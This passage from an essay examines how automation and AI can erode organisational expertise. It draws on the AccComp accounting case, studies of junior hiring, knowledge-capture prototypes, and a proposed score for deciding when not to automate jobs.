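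In 2015 AccComp's senior managers withdrew the program to run the whole company on one accounting system. The employee responsible for knowledge left soon afterwards. Some months later clients and the tax office began asking why the figures did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between the two sets of rules, because the old program had done so automatically and the accountants "didn't even know" it. The company had to call in consultants from the program's maker.

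Staff then relearned the work by studying the law, taking compulsory courses and reverse-engineering the old program's calculations from its stored records. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, adds that one of the accountants had never done the work by hand, so the program had kept her from ever acquiring the skill.

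The managers' decision bears more directly on strategy than the accountants' errors. The managers chose to withdraw the program without fully knowing what it did or how much their staff depended on it. The accountants no longer knew which functions to ask for in the new system, so they could not correct the managers. One accountant recalled the planners talking about leaving out some "luxury feature", which turned out to be the function that recorded the differences. People who had lost touch with the work made a poor plan and did not find out for months, much as the fourth and fifth steps predict.

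The head of the unit knew the work very well, but her experience did not prevent the loss. She discovered it only after the program was gone, when she asked where a number came from and an accountant said it came from the program's report. An experienced manager may be able to spot a bad answer, but she has little reason to ask questions while the software's answers are good.

This is still a small case. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues held 25 interviews with 16 people, some of them outside the firm, and nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after. Only three of the people interviewed for the earlier paper had used both the old program and its replacement. The recovery was also easier than it might be elsewhere, because the tax rules were written down and the program's maker still employed people who understood them.

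### Fewer junior jobs

If AI is closing off the way people gain experience, young workers should be affected first. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Ide cites a 2025 paper by the same researchers, which put the relative decline at 16% and found no matching fall in senior positions. He also cites Hosseini and Lichtinger, who found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms and left senior employment unchanged.

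But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that youth hiring had also fallen in Canadian jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a more general cause, such as a weak economy. The American and Canadian findings may both be right, since they come from different countries and the American one concerns an employment gap between groups of workers rather than hiring. Ide mentions other studies with conflicting results, including one from Denmark, where many workers adopted chatbots with little measurable effect on earnings.

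Even the American figure shows only that fewer people are entering the profession. A profession that trains about a fifth fewer people will have fewer experts in 30 years, but it will still have some, and a few dozen good warhead designers were once enough for the whole United States. The retirement calculation given earlier would apply in full only if newcomers stopped gaining experience altogether.

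Hiring data could also miss the problem. A firm might recruit as many graduates as before but have them spend their days passing requests to an AI agent, learning very little. Ide also notes that none of the studies he reviews follows displaced juniors to their next jobs, so the only evidence on whether they are learning from worse teachers is anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms. To test the argument, researchers would need to measure what junior staff do all day and, ten years later, how well they judge a plan.

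### Strategy as a separate skill

Many people doubt the first step, with good reason. Deciding what is worth doing, reading an opponent and knowing when to stop are different skills from welding or coding, and people have long taught them through history and games. Governments routinely put civilians who have never fought in charge of armies. Skilled practitioners can also be poor strategists, since they tend to trust the methods that worked for them. Direct experience of big decisions is also scarce, since a manager may direct only two or three large projects in a career, but can study a hundred and play through many more. The engineer in The New Atlantis also seems to support this view, because the ability to design a system remained after the ability to write the code had gone.

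That engineer learned to design systems during ten years of building them. The essay shows that judgement can outlast the practical skill that produced it, which is reassuring about today's senior staff but is not evidence about people who never had the skill. The naval officers who learned from war games had also spent years on ships. A civilian minister can usually ask a general, but if machines did the fighting, eventually no general would have fought. Games cannot fully replace advisers with that experience, because somebody has to know the real work well enough to notice when a game's rules are wrong.

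Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to take over routine chip design work. In *Academia x Industry*, a position paper from Meta and two American universities, they want universities to spend more time on higher-level skills, such as stating exactly what a chip must do and checking whether a design does it. But they hold that nobody can judge a design decision without having struggled with a similar one, and they want every designer to work through the main difficulties at least once.

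That would take far less time than a career of manual work, and it would greatly weaken the third step, since newcomers would do some of the work even if machines did most of it. Lee and colleagues offer it as professional opinion, without an experiment, and admit that it is hard to say how much practice is enough. They also point out that a university course can hardly reproduce a chip programme that lasts several years, in which early decisions limit all the later ones. A strategist needs to understand those long-term consequences above all, and they are the hardest thing to teach in a short exercise.

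### AI as a record and a tutor

AI might also preserve knowledge that organisations used to lose when people retired. An assistant can record the reasons for decisions while someone works, rather than in an interview at the end of their career. It can search those records in seconds and teach each newcomer at any hour. Each Stinger engineer could train only a few people, and only while still alive and well. Ide accepts that AI might spread expertise in this way. He cites a study in which customer-support staff resolved 15% more problems when an AI assistant suggested replies, although that measures how well people work with help, not what they have learned.

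*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) presents a prototype of such a system. Each employee's AI assistant keeps a record of the problems its user has worked through. When a colleague faces a similar problem, the colleague's assistant can retrieve the reasoning and pass it on, even if the two people have never met. Sundaresan says this captures only a residue of tacit knowledge. He uses a later scheme by Harry Collins, which separates knowledge that people could pass on in the right circumstances from bodily skill and from knowledge that a whole group holds. The system can capture only the first kind, and Sundaresan has not yet measured whether it helps anyone.

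People may also withhold what they know. Sundaresan hypothesises that staff will share less if a central system makes everything they contribute visible, but the studies he cites on monitoring are mixed. The laser builders kept quiet for competitive reasons, and an employee who expects to train a replacement, human or machine, has a similar motive.

An assistant that learns from conversations would also miss a condition that nobody knew was important, like the impurity in Fogbank. An automated factory might do better than a human one. Its machines can log every temperature and batch of material, so an engineer investigating a failure could compare thousands of good and bad runs. The comparison would reveal the cause only if some instrument happened to measure it.

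At first the records would hold the reasoning of people who had done the job. As machines took over the work, the records would come to hold mostly the machines' own actions, along with the instructions of people who had never done it. A newcomer could still learn a great deal from them about how the work is done, but reading them, or asking a tutor about them, might not teach the newcomer to tell when the tutor is wrong. Lee and colleagues want organisations to write down as much expertise as possible in a form AI can use, but still insist that designers need practice of their own.

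### Skills that a machine keeps

Perhaps none of this matters much if the machine is good. Programmers once wrote in assembly language, which spells out a processor's individual instructions, and hardly anyone now suffers from having forgotten it. Keeping up a skill that nobody uses takes time from learning more useful ones. AccComp's program made the accountants' work easier and more accurate for years, and the trouble began only when the company switched it off. Rinta-Kahila (2024), in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, reports that the firm's accounting manager still thought the software highly beneficial. If the machine has learned from experience what carrying out a plan involves, it could help with strategy too, because people could ask it whether their plan is feasible.

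This is the strongest reply, and it is probably right for many skills. It depends on the machine staying available and on people being able to judge its work.

An organisation can lose a machine that still works. AccComp gave up a reliable program to tidy its computer systems. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, lists other reasons for losing AI systems, including a supplier leaving the market, regulatory action and public anger. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud until 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry later found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Frimpong argues that switching a system off does not bring back the human ability it displaced. His evidence of lost skill comes partly from the AccComp study, so his paper explains the danger but adds little measurement of it. A supplier also gains bargaining power over a customer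 who can no longer do without its product.

An organisation can prepare for the loss of an AI system by keeping a second supplier or a copy of the system that it can run itself. It could probably replace one AI model with another far more easily than Y-12 could replace its retired staff, and losing one need not be a disaster if several good systems are on the market.

Judging the machine's work is the harder condition to meet. In some fields people can check an answer they could never have produced. A computer can verify a mathematical proof line by line, and a test can show whether a program gives the right output. Strategic plans can't be checked this way. A plan to build six reactors or defend an island may take ten years to succeed or fail, and even then people will disagree about why. If people ask the machine whether the plan is sound, somebody still has to decide whether to believe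 the answer.

People are not very good at judging how much AI helps them, even in work they know well. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure is a poor guide to today's tools. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant, because they were experts working on familiar code. Rohde argues that managers make a similar mistake on a larger scale when they see good output, conclude that the machine has replaced their staff's ability, and stop training new people. He offers this as a theory, and some of his evidence about the limits of AI is already out of date.

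The reply therefore works best for skills where people can quickly check the results and can replace the machines. Organisations would have to decide which skills those are before their experienced staff leave. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), by researchers at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, proposes scoring each job from 0 to 1 for the tacit knowledge at risk, and keeping a person in any job that scores 0.70 or more. The score's weights come from discussion among colleagues, and the researchers have tried the method only on simplified examples. One of these, a senior role that needs a great deal of expert judgement, scores about 0.56, so the test would allow the bank to automate it. But the researchers assume that the score rises by 0.03 a year as AI handles the routine cases and people forget. After five years the role would score 0.71, and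 the method would call for a review. By then, some of the people whose knowledge the review is meant to protect may have left.
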